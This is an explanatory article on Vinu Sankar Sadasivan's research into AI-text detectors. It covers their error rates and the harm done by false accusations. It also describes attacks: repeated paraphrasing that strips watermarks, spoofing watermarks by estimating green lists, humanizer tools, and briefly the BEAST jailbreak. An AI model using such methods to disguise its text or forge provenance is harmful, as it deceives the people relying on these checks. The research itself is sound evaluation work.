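# Vinu Sankar Sadasivan on AI-Text Detection and Fast Attacks on Language Models

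## Who is Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, and why does he warn against relying on AI-text detectors?

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. Teachers use them to check homework, and publishers use them to check submissions. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan is a machine-learning security researcher who studies how these programs fail. In his best-known work, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (March 2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues attacked the main kinds of detector and derived an upper limit on how well any detector can perform. He also works on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. His 2024 attack, BEAST, finds them in a minute or two on one graphics processor. He thinks, roughly, that detectors help against people who make no effort to hide their use of AI, but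 that nobody should rely on them completely.

Sadasivan earned his undergraduate degree in computer science at IIT Gandhinagar in 2020 and stayed on for a year as a research fellow. In August 2021 he moved to the University of Maryland to work under Soheil Feizi, a co-author of the detection paper. According to his CV, he worked on watermarking at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory in Paris, from May to August 2024. That September he started at Google DeepMind, where he worked on jailbreaking multimodal models, which take in sound or images as well as text.

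He has since finished the doctorate. The notice *PhD Defense* (2025) scheduled his defence for 20 May 2025, and the university's repository holds his dissertation, *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI* (2025). His homepage still describes him as a final-year PhD candidate on the job market, but its newest news items date from November 2024. His present employer is unclear. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, a March 2026 conference paper by Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, lists his affiliations as DeepMind and Maryland, but the dissertation already contains that work, so the affiliations may only reflect where he did it.

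### Four kinds of detector

The dissertation covers image classifiers, image watermarks and hallucinations as well as text. In much of it, Sadasivan takes a system that works on ordinary inputs and tests what happens when someone tries to break it. For text, he distinguishes four kinds of system.

A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from labelled examples of human and AI text. OpenAI made one by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an older language model, to tell GPT-2's output from other writing. Such a detector must be trained further on new examples for each new language model. Sadasivan compared the approach to software that sorts pictures of dogs from pictures of cats in a 2025 podcast interview, MLOps Community's *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI*, and said he thought most detectors in use worked this way.

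Zero-shot detectors need no training of their own. They run the text through a language model and measure how well the model predicts each word. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models favour likely words. DetectGPT, a tool from Stanford, refines this approach by making small changes to a passage and checking whether the changed versions are less probable, since AI text tends to be more probable than slight variations of it.

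A retrieval-based detector requires the company that runs a language model to store what the model writes. The detector searches those stored outputs for a passage close in meaning to the suspect text. Sadasivan notes that storing users' conversations may cause serious privacy problems.

The fourth kind looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the developer puts into the model's output. In the scheme Sadasivan describes most often, a pseudo-random generator splits the model's vocabulary, say 50,000 words, into a green list and a red list. The previous word seeds the generator, so the lists change at every step. The model then favours green words but can still choose a red one, so "Obama" can follow "Barack" even when it is on the red list. A human writer doesn't know the lists and picks green words about half of the time, whereas the watermarked passage in his example is 90%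 green. In a 200-word passage, that is about 180 green words, compared with an expected 100 for a human, whose count would seldom differ from that by more than 15 by chance.

### Thresholds and error rates

Each of these methods gives a text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged as AI-written. Suppose four human essays score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four AI essays score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four AI essays, a detection rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four human essays, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false positive, but the detector then misses two AI essays instead of one.

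Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random AI text scores above a random human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AI essay has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.81.

Two detectors with the same high AUROC can differ greatly in how many AI texts they catch without falsely accusing human writers. Suppose one detector gives 1% of human texts the highest scores of all and otherwise ranks every AI text above every human one. Its AUROC is 0.99, yet it cannot flag any AI text without also flagging that 1% of human texts. Suppose another detector ranks 1% of AI texts below all human ones and the rest above them. Its AUROC is also 0.99, but it can catch 99% of AI texts with no false accusations. This difference matters more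 to a school than the AUROC does, so many evaluations also report the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of AI texts caught when the threshold lets 99% of human texts through.

### The harm of a wrong flag

On the MLOps Community podcast, Sadasivan said he would not call tools that estimate what percentage of a text is AI-written "bullshit", but "something which we should be not completely relying on". Much of his concern is about students. A vendor can set its detector's threshold to catch more cheats or to accuse fewer innocent people, and he pointed out that catching more may look better commercially, at least until false accusations damage the vendor's reputation. He also asked, "do we really want to use this for such strict plagiarism detections?" He would rather people learned to use language models as tools.

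In The Daily Beast's *AI Written Homework Is Rising So Are False Accusations*, Sadasivan also said that excitement around AI had pushed schools into using detectors without fully understanding how they worked or whether they were reliable. In the same interview, he acknowledged that plagiarism, the problem schools were trying to solve, was a real risk of unregulated language models.

Some of the blunter statements that people associate with the paper are Feizi's. In the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?*, Feizi says that current detectors "aren't reliable in practical scenarios" and warns that accused writers often have no way to dispute a flag. The article mentions Sadasivan only as a co-author. But his CV lists a May 2024 talk to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, titled "Can AI-Generated Content be Reliably Detected?", and *IEEE Spectrum* interviewed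 him on the subject that February.

The harm from wrong flags depends on both the detector's error rate and the share of texts that are AI-written. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and correctly passes 95% of human ones. Suppose it checks 10,000 essays, of which 100 (1%) are AI-written. It flags 95 of those and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 human essays, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged essays are AI-written. A teacher who treats a flag as 95% certain is therefore wrong about five times out of six.

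If half of the essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones. 95% of its flags are then right, even though the detector itself is no better. A lower false positive rate also helps. If the rate were 1% instead of 5%, the class with 100 AI essays would produce 99 wrong flags and 95 right ones, so a flag would be right about half the time. Schnell adds that a figure such as "98% AI-generated" need not be a probability. It may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made.

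Northern Illinois University calculates that if 2.235 million first-year students in the United States each wrote ten essays without AI, even a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 223,500 essays.

Detectors can also make more errors on some groups of writers than on others. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment, which Schnell recounts. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English-language examination. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89. The likely cause was low perplexity, which means that the text was predictable. People writing in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary and more familiar constructions, and several early detectors treated predictable text as a sign of machine writing. When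 the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, so the detectors were less likely to flag the essays after an AI had edited them.

That result comes from the detectors of 2023. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for graduate schools. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native writers. The two findings are compatible because Jiang and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on one standardised kind of writing, while Liang and colleagues tested general off-the-shelf tools. A school that buys a general detector cannot assume that it is as fair as a purpose-built one, but it also has no good reason to assume a 61% error rate today.

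General tools have improved, and some commercial detectors now come close to zero false positives in tests. But Patrick Traynor and co-authors judge current detectors neither effective nor robust in a security paper reported by the University of Florida (2026). Some institutions have rules that fit Sadasivan's advice. The University at Buffalo told the ABA Journal, in *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, that instructors must have evidence beyond detection software in misconduct cases.

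### Evasion and false security

A detector can also fail by passing AI text as human. According to the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust*, this gives a university a false sense of security about its assessments. Sadasivan approaches the problem as a security researcher would, asking how a detector performs against someone who wants to beat it. That could be a student who has used a chatbot, or a fraudster who wants an automated agent to pass for a person while it works through a long list of victims. He raised this kind of fraud on the podcast alongside plagiarism.

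His main evidence is that rewording AI text with a second language model defeats many detectors, and that an attacker can also make human text look like a model's. But he does not think evasion is always easy. In early 2025 he told MLOps Community that every few months he tried to get past detectors just by asking chatbots for a different style, and that this had become harder. Asking a chatbot to imitate a well-known speaker had worked about a year before but no longer did. He guessed that developers had trained their models to be easier to recognise or that the detectors had improved, but said a few manual trials did not amount to a study.

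Sadasivan rates watermarking highest among detection methods, as "one layer of security". He thinks it works very well for catching people who copy text straight out of a model. Tom Goldstein, also at Maryland, is more enthusiastic. In the University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, Goldstein prefers watermarking to other forms of detection because it is extremely unlikely to produce a false accusation. Sadasivan's reservation is largely about coverage. If one company watermarks and another does not, anyone with something to hide will use the second company's model. If every company has its own scheme, a checker has to test for all of them. He also says that "to some extent we have done the damage already", because capable open models without watermarks are on people's hard disks, where no later rule can reach them.

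Raschka explains in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* that Anthropic has since announced it will watermark the text its Claude models write. This addresses part of Sadasivan's complaint about companies, but not his complaint about the open models.

### How the claim changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version of the paper made a stronger claim than the published one. In March 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that detectors were "not reliable in practical scenarios" and that even the best possible detector would do only marginally better than chance against a sufficiently good language model. This was easy to believe given the tools of the time. Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?* reported that OpenAI's new classifier caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. At those rates, about a quarter of flags would be wrong even if half of the texts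 were AI-written. DetectGPT did much better and scored 95% on text from one open model.

*Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, by Sadasivan and co-authors, appeared in a journal in 2025 with a longer title that mentions a stress test "under various attacks". The new abstract acknowledges that detectors are "effective under their specific settings" and describes testing them "in the presence of an attacker". It reports that detectors vary in their sensitivity to the attacks and that rewording slightly reduces text quality. The earlier abstract included an impossibility result, but the new one presents the theory more modestly, as offering "insights into the fundamental challenges" of detection as models improve.

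The 2025 wording makes a narrower claim. The 2023 wording could be read as applying to detectors in everyday use, including on students who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged. The 2025 wording concerns people who work to evade detection, which is what the experiments had always tested. In conversation, Sadasivan has kept more of the original claim. On the podcast, in the same year as the journal version, he said that no foolproof technique exists against a determined attacker, and that according to the theory "there will not exist anything like that".

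## How well do AI-text detectors withstand paraphrasing and forgery?

Sadasivan and his co-authors tested detectors against two kinds of attack. In paraphrasing, a second language model rewords AI text so that detectors pass it as human. In forgery, or spoofing, an attacker gets text that a model did not write flagged as that model's output. Paraphrasing weakened nearly every detector they tested, though some far less than others. Forgery worked best against the watermark and the retrieval-based detector. Commercial detectors have since become very accurate on unaltered AI text, but their results on disguised text still vary widely.

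### Why rewording works

Paraphrasing replaces a model's likely word choices with others that a zero-shot detector may score as less predictable. A trained detector relies on patterns learned from particular models, and paraphrasing may remove them. A retrieval-based detector compares a text's meaning with that of stored model outputs, so one faithful paraphrase hardly affects it. But repeated paraphrasing can gradually change the meaning until the text no longer matches the stored original.

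In the green-list watermark, the preceding word sets which words the model favours, and a detector with the key can count them without needing the model itself. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give the formula for judging whether the count is too high to be chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose γ is a quarter and the passage has 300 tokens. Unmarked text would have about 75 green tokens, and a detector with a threshold of z = 4 would flag any passage with at least 105. A watermarked passage with 180 green tokens has a z of 14.

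Rewording breaks up the pairs of neighbouring words that carry the watermark. If only a fifth of the pairs survive, those 60 tokens are still green 60% of the time, but the other 240 are green only by chance, or 25% of the time. The expected number of green tokens is then 36 + 60 = 96, which gives a z-score of 2.8, too low for the detector to flag the passage.

### The paraphrasing tests

In their main test, Sadasivan and colleagues compared 1,000 continuations of news articles by a watermarked model, each about 300 tokens long, with 1,000 passages of the same length from the real articles. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 99.8% of the watermarked passages. After one rewording, it caught 80.7% when the paraphraser was a purpose-built model and 54.6% when it was a general chat model. Two rewordings brought the rate below 50%, and five brought it below 20%. The paper's introduction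 quotes a fall to 9.7%, one of the most favourable results for the attacker. Shorter texts were easier to disguise. On passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the detector did about as well as guessing after repeated rewording.

The researchers also ran a wider comparison on text from Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for five of the detectors.

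| Detector | Kind | No rewording | One rewording | Five rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi watermark | Watermark | 98.8% | 53.2% | 26.4% |
| Likelihood threshold | Zero-shot | 99.2% | 65.2% | 47.6% |
| DetectGPT (best variant) | Zero-shot | 61.2% | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI's large RoBERTa | Trained | 64.8% | 60.0% | 52.4% |
| MAGE | Trained | 45.7% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

The Kuditipudi watermark, a later design that does not distort the model's word probabilities, lost almost three quarters of its detection rate. MAGE's detection rate barely changed. It missed more than half of the AI texts before rewording, but after five rewordings it caught more of them than the watermark did.

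Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that the trained detectors held up partly because their training data included some of the same human texts. MAGE's training data includes passages from the same news collection. A detector that correctly classifies those passages as human can use a low threshold and still avoid false positives, but it would not have this advantage with a new student's essay. Results on other material support this caution. On news-style text from GPT-2, the large RoBERTa detector caught every passage before rewording and 92.5% after one pass by a small paraphraser. On articles about subjects such as cybersecurity and marketing, it caught only 0.6% before rewording, even though its AUROC there was 0.86.

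The retrieval-based detector caught almost all of the AI passages after one rewording, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five. The detector may have missed the same content in new words, or the content may have changed, in which case finding no match was correct. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) raises this question and leaves it open.

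### Did the texts keep their meaning?

According to Sadasivan and colleagues, rewording degrades the text only slightly in many cases. They reworded 20 watermarked passages five times in succession and had three online workers rate every version from 1 to 5. For the purpose-built paraphraser, about 70% of content ratings were 4 or 5, as were 89% of ratings for grammar and text quality. The introduction's figure of 77% for content covers only the second round. By the fifth round it was 61%, and in 17.5% of ratings the text kept the original's topic but had lost most of its information.

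Even a rating of 4 allows for changes in "some minor factual details". The general chat model did better, with 83% of its content ratings at 4 or 5, yet it gets basic facts wrong in one of the paper's own examples. In the original passage, Ireland's under-19 women's football team has beaten Bulgaria and Greece and is to play Wales in Aberystwyth. By the third rewording, the team is Northern Ireland's and has beaten Spain and Scotland. By the fourth, the match is in Cardiff. In another example, from the purpose-built paraphraser, surgeons remove a patient's appendix in the original and "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths" in the paraphrase.

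An automated test gave more favourable results. A language model answered questions about 200 passages with 97% accuracy, and its score never fell below 95.5% after rewording. But the published instructions gave the model the correct answer and asked only whether its own answer matched. The model could have said yes without finding the answer in the passage, so this test is weaker evidence than the human ratings.

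The average ratings also don't show whether the passages that escaped detection were the ones that had lost their meaning. How much this matters depends on the use. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that someone writing a social media post can tolerate more errors than someone writing a news article, and that an attacker could correct mistakes by hand. A spammer may not care about factual errors, such as the wrong team playing in Cardiff, but a student who hands in an essay with wrong facts may be caught even by a teacher who has no detector.

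### Forgery

A watermark's false positive rate measures how often an innocent writer uses too many green words by chance, which happens very rarely. It does not cover someone who uses them on purpose.

Forgery is possible because the model has to use the watermark in everything it writes. If the green list depends only on the preceding word, some word pairs appear more often in the model's output than in ordinary English. An observer who collects enough output can estimate which words the model favours without seeing the key. Sadasivan and colleagues did this for a small set of common words, and a person then used the estimated lists to write passages. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, meaning the forged human texts almost always looked more watermarked than the model's real output. The one example in the paper is repetitive and clumsy, but it passed the detection threshold with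 42.6% green tokens, and a forger who wanted to embarrass a company with an offensive text might not need good prose.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in lists that depend on one word. They describe a version whose lists depend on several words, which makes the pattern harder to learn. But changing one word can then disturb the lists at several positions, so this version may also be easier to remove.

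Sadasivan and colleagues fooled the retrieval-based detector every time. A match in its database shows that a model once produced similar text, but not whether the model came up with the ideas or reworded a person's writing. The detector may also flag a student's original draft of an essay if the student then asked a chatbot to polish it, because the polished version in the database is a close match.

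The trained detectors held up much better. In a cruder test, the researchers mixed 200 human texts with a passage that the detector already classified as AI writing. The detection rate at 1% false positives went from 99.0% to 98.5% for the large RoBERTa detector and rose for the smaller version. DetectGPT's rate fell from 24.0% to 5.5%.

### Replies from watermark and retrieval researchers

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, agreed with Sadasivan that paraphrasing can evade detectors. Their paraphraser cut DetectGPT's detection rate at 1% false positives from 70.3% to 4.6%. But they objected that Sadasivan's first paper had drawn a pessimistic conclusion without considering retrieval. They built a database of 15 million model outputs and searched it for matches to paraphrased passages. At the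 same false-positive rate, the search detected 97.3% of paraphrases in a dataset drawn from books and 80.4% in one drawn from Wikipedia.

Those results are for text reworded once, and Sadasivan and colleagues also found in later experiments that retrieval still works in that case. The disagreement is about repeated rewording, where the evidence that the text loses meaning is also strongest. Retrieval therefore looks like a good defence against a quick paraphrase, provided that the company stores the text its model generates and lets others search it.

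Kirchenbauer and colleagues, several of them also at Maryland, argued that researchers should ask how much text a detector needs, since the traces that survive rewording add up as a text gets longer. In the example with a fifth of the word pairs left, 300 tokens were too few to reach the threshold, but a little over 600 would be enough. In their experiments, the watermark's AUROC after machine paraphrasing was above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. They also asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages by hand, with prizes for the most successful at removing the watermark. The students removed it more effectively than the machines did, but the detector could still identify their versions after about 800 tokens on average, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

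Eight hundred tokens is roughly 600 words, so this result is reassuring for essays but of little use for reviews or social media posts. The apparent conflict with Sadasivan is also partly due to differences in testing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' machine paraphrasers reworded each text once, while his lowest figures come from five rounds. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can also have a poor detection rate at 1% false positives. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that watermarks may be more reliable on longer texts, but say that length does not guarantee a foolproof defence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues accept that a sufficiently motivated attacker can break a watermark, but argue that doing so takes effort, whereas unmarked AI text escapes detection by default.

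Watermarks are also now used in products. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presented Google's SynthID-Text, which slightly biases how the model picks each word. According to Nature Asia, this watermark was easier to detect than earlier ones, and a comparison across about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini suggested that one version does not reduce text quality. Rewording is still a problem, because a paraphraser without the watermark replaces marked words with unmarked ones.

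### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues reported that a stronger form of paraphrasing reduced detection by an average of 87.88% across eight detectors. Ordinary rewording is less dependable and, according to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), can even make a text easier for one newer zero-shot detector to flag.

The original experiments used research tools and small models, most now badly out of date. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared an open RoBERTa detector of that generation with three commercial products on 1,992 human passages and matching texts from four recent models. Even with thresholds chosen to favor it, the old detector flagged between 31% and 78% of the human texts as AI-written, depending on the genre. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human texts, Originality.ai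 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%.

Later tests also found few false positives. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products on 495 passages that 99 authors had written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Each product missed at most two of 297 AI passages written from a simple request. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero classified all 200 human texts correctly. Samples of this size cannot show that a detector never errs, since one with a true false-positive rate of around 0.6% could still make no errors on 495 passages.

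*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the most realistic evidence, drawn from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Each applicant submits at least five essays and so has several chances of being wrongly flagged. Among those who applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% and Pangram 0.3%. These rates count only confident verdicts from GPTZero, and both tools made more errors when the researchers included "mixed" verdicts. The researchers found no sign that international applicants fared worse, whereas the 2023 experiment found a 61% error rate for non-native writers.

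Not every detector is this accurate. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a trial in which other tools misclassified every human text. Good detectors also disagree outside controlled tests. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers used GPTZero to check 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and nobody knows which was right. Pangram had labelled 108 of those articles AI, while GPTZero labelled them human.

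Disguised text is still much harder to detect. When Epoch AI prompted models to imitate a particular author, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones, even though the output had not been reworded.

Tests of "humanizers", products that rewrite AI text to get past detectors, gave conflicting results. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer passages after one humanizer had rewritten them, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used a different humanizer on AI-written versions of 642 academic abstracts, and both detectors missed more than 96% of them. They did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning. The two studies used different humanizers, detector versions and kinds of text,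 so a detector's success against one humanizer does not reliably predict its success against another.

Detector companies can train their models to recognise text altered by these products. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a paper by Pangram staff, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and described a detector that could recognise their output with few false positives. Pangram says it also has internal models that catch humanized text almost perfectly, but it does not release them because they wrongly flag more human writing. It accepts missing some humanized text to keep those false positives down.

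Detectors that rarely flag purely human writing can still flag people who use AI as an editor. Neither detector in Karr and colleagues' study flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model reworked the prose of those abstracts and of newer ones, GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% and Pangram 64% to 80%. The model could do more than correct grammar, and whether such a flag is a mistake depends on the school's rules. But under these conditions, a student who wrote an essay and had AI improve the wording would be far more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write all of it and ran it through the humanizer.

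## Does mathematics make reliable detection impossible?

Mathematics alone does not make reliable detection impossible. Sadasivan and his co-authors proved a limit on how well any detector can perform, and the proof is sound. But the limit depends on how much human and AI writing overlap, which the theorem does not specify. The researchers also assumed that the overlap would grow as language models improved. Their evidence for this is weak, and the success of current detectors on unaltered AI text suggests that it has not happened for ordinary chatbot output. The limit matters more when someone deliberately makes AI text resemble human writing.

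### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two probability distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any set of texts, a human and a model each have some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities over all possible sets.

Suppose every essay has one of four styles:

| Style | Share of human essays | Share of AI essays |
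|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 40% |

The difference is largest for C and D together, which make up 70% of AI essays and 30% of human ones, so TV is 0.4. The overlap is the remaining 0.6, which is also the sum of the smaller figure in each row.

A detector that uses only the style does best by flagging C and D. It then misses 30% of AI essays and wrongly flags 30% of human ones. Schnell explains that when human and AI texts are equally common, no detector can have an average error rate below (1 − TV)/2, which is 30% here. Better software cannot lower that figure, because the essays don't contain the information needed to do so. An error rate of zero requires a TV of 1, which means the model could never produce a text that a person might write.

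### The theorem and its proof

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that for any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. By the definition of total variation distance (TV), the share of AI texts that fall in that set can exceed the share of human texts that do by at most TV. The detection rate is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it cannot exceed 1.

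The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The highest possible curve starts at a detection rate of TV, rises steadily to 1 at a false positive rate of 1 − TV, and then stays flat. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV), and the area under the flat part is TV, for a total of 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
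|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

A detector that catches 90% of AI texts at 1% false positives needs a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89, which means the two kinds of writing can overlap by no more than 11%. At a TV of 0.5, a school that tolerates only 1% false positives would miss about half of the AI essays, even though the detector's AUROC of 0.875 may look respectable.

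These figures are ceilings, and even the best possible detector may score below them. In the four-style example, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.82 AUROC, but the best detector reaches only 0.75. Sadasivan and colleagues also show that for any distribution of human writing, there is an AI distribution for which the best detector reaches the ceiling exactly, so no formula that uses only TV can give a lower ceiling that always holds.

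The theorem's proof works for any two distributions, such as Barack Obama's speeches and the output of a model imitating him. Sadasivan and colleagues are therefore right about the proof when they reject a common criticism, repeated in the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, that the theorem treats all human writing as a single "monolithic" distribution. But each pair of distributions has its own total variation distance, so a result for one pair doesn't carry over to another.

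### Do better models write more like people?

When Sadasivan and colleagues predict that detection will get harder, they also assume that the total variation distance between human and AI text falls as models improve. They call this assumption intuitive and offer two experiments in support, but acknowledge that the true distance is extremely difficult to estimate from a limited number of texts.

For the first, they invented a language in which every sequence was three tokens long and a random table set the chance of each token following another. This let them calculate TV exactly. They then trained small LSTMs, an older type of neural network, on 20,000 sequences. The larger networks matched the language more closely, as one would expect when their only task was to copy the data.

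The second experiment compared text from GPT-2 models of several sizes with WebText, a collection of human writing from the web. There are far too many possible passages to estimate their probabilities directly, so the researchers sorted all tokens into five classes and compared sequences of classes. The estimated TV was lower for larger models at every sequence length they tried.

This kind of sorting can hide differences but cannot create them. If styles A and D from the earlier example were put into one class and B and C into another, each class would hold half of the human essays and half of the AI essays. The measured TV would be 0, although the true value is 0.4. The GPT-2 estimates are therefore lower bounds, and they can fall while the true distance stays the same or even grows. For example, a larger model might arrange types of words more as humans do while still overusing particular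 words.

Neither experiment involved a chatbot. Developers train chat models further to give answers that people rate highly, which may make their text less like ordinary human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which they attribute to Kirchenbauer and colleagues and to the DetectGPT paper.

Detector tests now provide better evidence about ordinary chatbot text. A detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, so a detector that works well shows that TV is large. In Epoch AI's 2026 tests, Pangram and GPTZero made almost no errors when the AI passages came from a simple request, so TV for that kind of text must be close to 1, even though the models are far stronger than those of 2023.

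Sadasivan and colleagues reply that their result is about people who try to evade detection. They note that most public models are not designed to be stealthy, but some services are, and these should improve. This is a more defensible claim. Epoch AI's detectors missed more passages when the models imitated a particular author, but still caught enough to suggest a TV of about 0.8 or more.

A detector's failure is less informative, because a better detector might have succeeded. When 96% of a humanizer's output gets past two detection products, that output may overlap heavily with human writing, or the products may just be bad at recognising it.

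### How much text does a detector need?

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argued that the impossibility claim was too pessimistic because it considered one sample at a time. Their example was a social media account that posts many times. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, each one adds evidence, and the total variation distance between collections of human and AI posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows.

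Suppose a phrase appears in 40% of AI posts and 20% of human ones. A detector that flags any post containing the phrase catches 40% of AI posts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. With many posts from one account, it can instead flag the account if the phrase appears in more than 30% of them. The detector then makes a mistake only if the observed share is at least 10 percentage points away from its expected value. The chance of this is at most e^(−2n × 0.1²) for n posts, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray. With 231 posts, both error rates are below 1%.

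Smaller differences require much more text. If the gap were 10 percentage points instead of 20, the same calculation would give 922 posts. In Chakraborty and colleagues' general formula, the number of samples also grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number needed.

Their experiments support this. The AUROC of the detectors they tested rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as texts got longer. Rewording reduced performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra evidence probably contributed to this surprisingly large gain.

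Sadasivan and colleagues answer that many detectors don't have hundreds of independent samples. A teacher has one essay and can't reasonably ask the student for several versions. The sentences in an essay are also related, so a detector that misjudges one is likely to misjudge others. A bot's operator could mix human posts with AI ones.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to related sentences, but this requires more text. It does not solve the teacher's problem. A 600-word essay might have 30 sentences, far fewer than the 231 independent samples in the example. And if a student habitually uses a phrase that chatbots also use often, more of the student's writing will only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer.

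The two theorems are compatible, as Schnell also concludes. Sadasivan's applies to texts of any length, and the TV between complete essays already reflects all of their sentences. The two groups dispute how large TV is for the amount of text a detector gets.

### Pseudorandomness and secret keys

According to Sadasivan and colleagues, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also raised a more technical objection. Language models usually pick words with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number called a seed into a sequence that looks random. For a given prompt and settings, each seed leads to one output. A seed of b bits therefore allows at most 2^b outputs, a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of them word for word. This makes TV almost 1, so the theorem no longer sets a useful limit.

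Sadasivan and colleagues accept this but reply that a detector would have to recognise those outputs, and no practical program could do so without knowing the seed. They define a computational version of TV that counts only the differences a program can find in polynomial time, meaning that its running time does not explode as the problem grows. For any such detector, they prove:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2 + ε

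Here TV is the distance for a model that uses true randomness, and ε is a correction that becomes negligible as the seed gets longer. The reply depends on a generator whose output is hard to distinguish from true randomness. With such a generator, an almost perfect detector exists in theory, but nobody could run it.

A watermark detector avoids this difficulty because it has the key. Using the earlier figures of 60% green tokens in watermarked text and 25% in ordinary text, and assuming tokens are independent, the Hoeffding calculation gives error rates below 1% after 76 tokens. Sadasivan and colleagues agree that TV between watermarked and human text can be high, which allows an AUROC near 1.

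Once a second model rewords the passage, the detector has to separate the paraphraser's versions from versions that people would write. If the TV between these is 0.1 and the detector flags 1% of the human versions, it can flag at most 11% of the paraphraser's, whatever watermark the original had. But the theorem doesn't show that a paraphraser achieves a TV that low, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues' success in detecting reworded text suggests that the TV is often higher.

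### Differences between students

In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) applies the same inequality to a school that does not know how each student normally writes. Even if AI text differs clearly from the average student's work, it may closely resemble some students' work. If a student's writing is within a TV of 0.05 of AI text, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must falsely flag at least 75% of that student's own essays.

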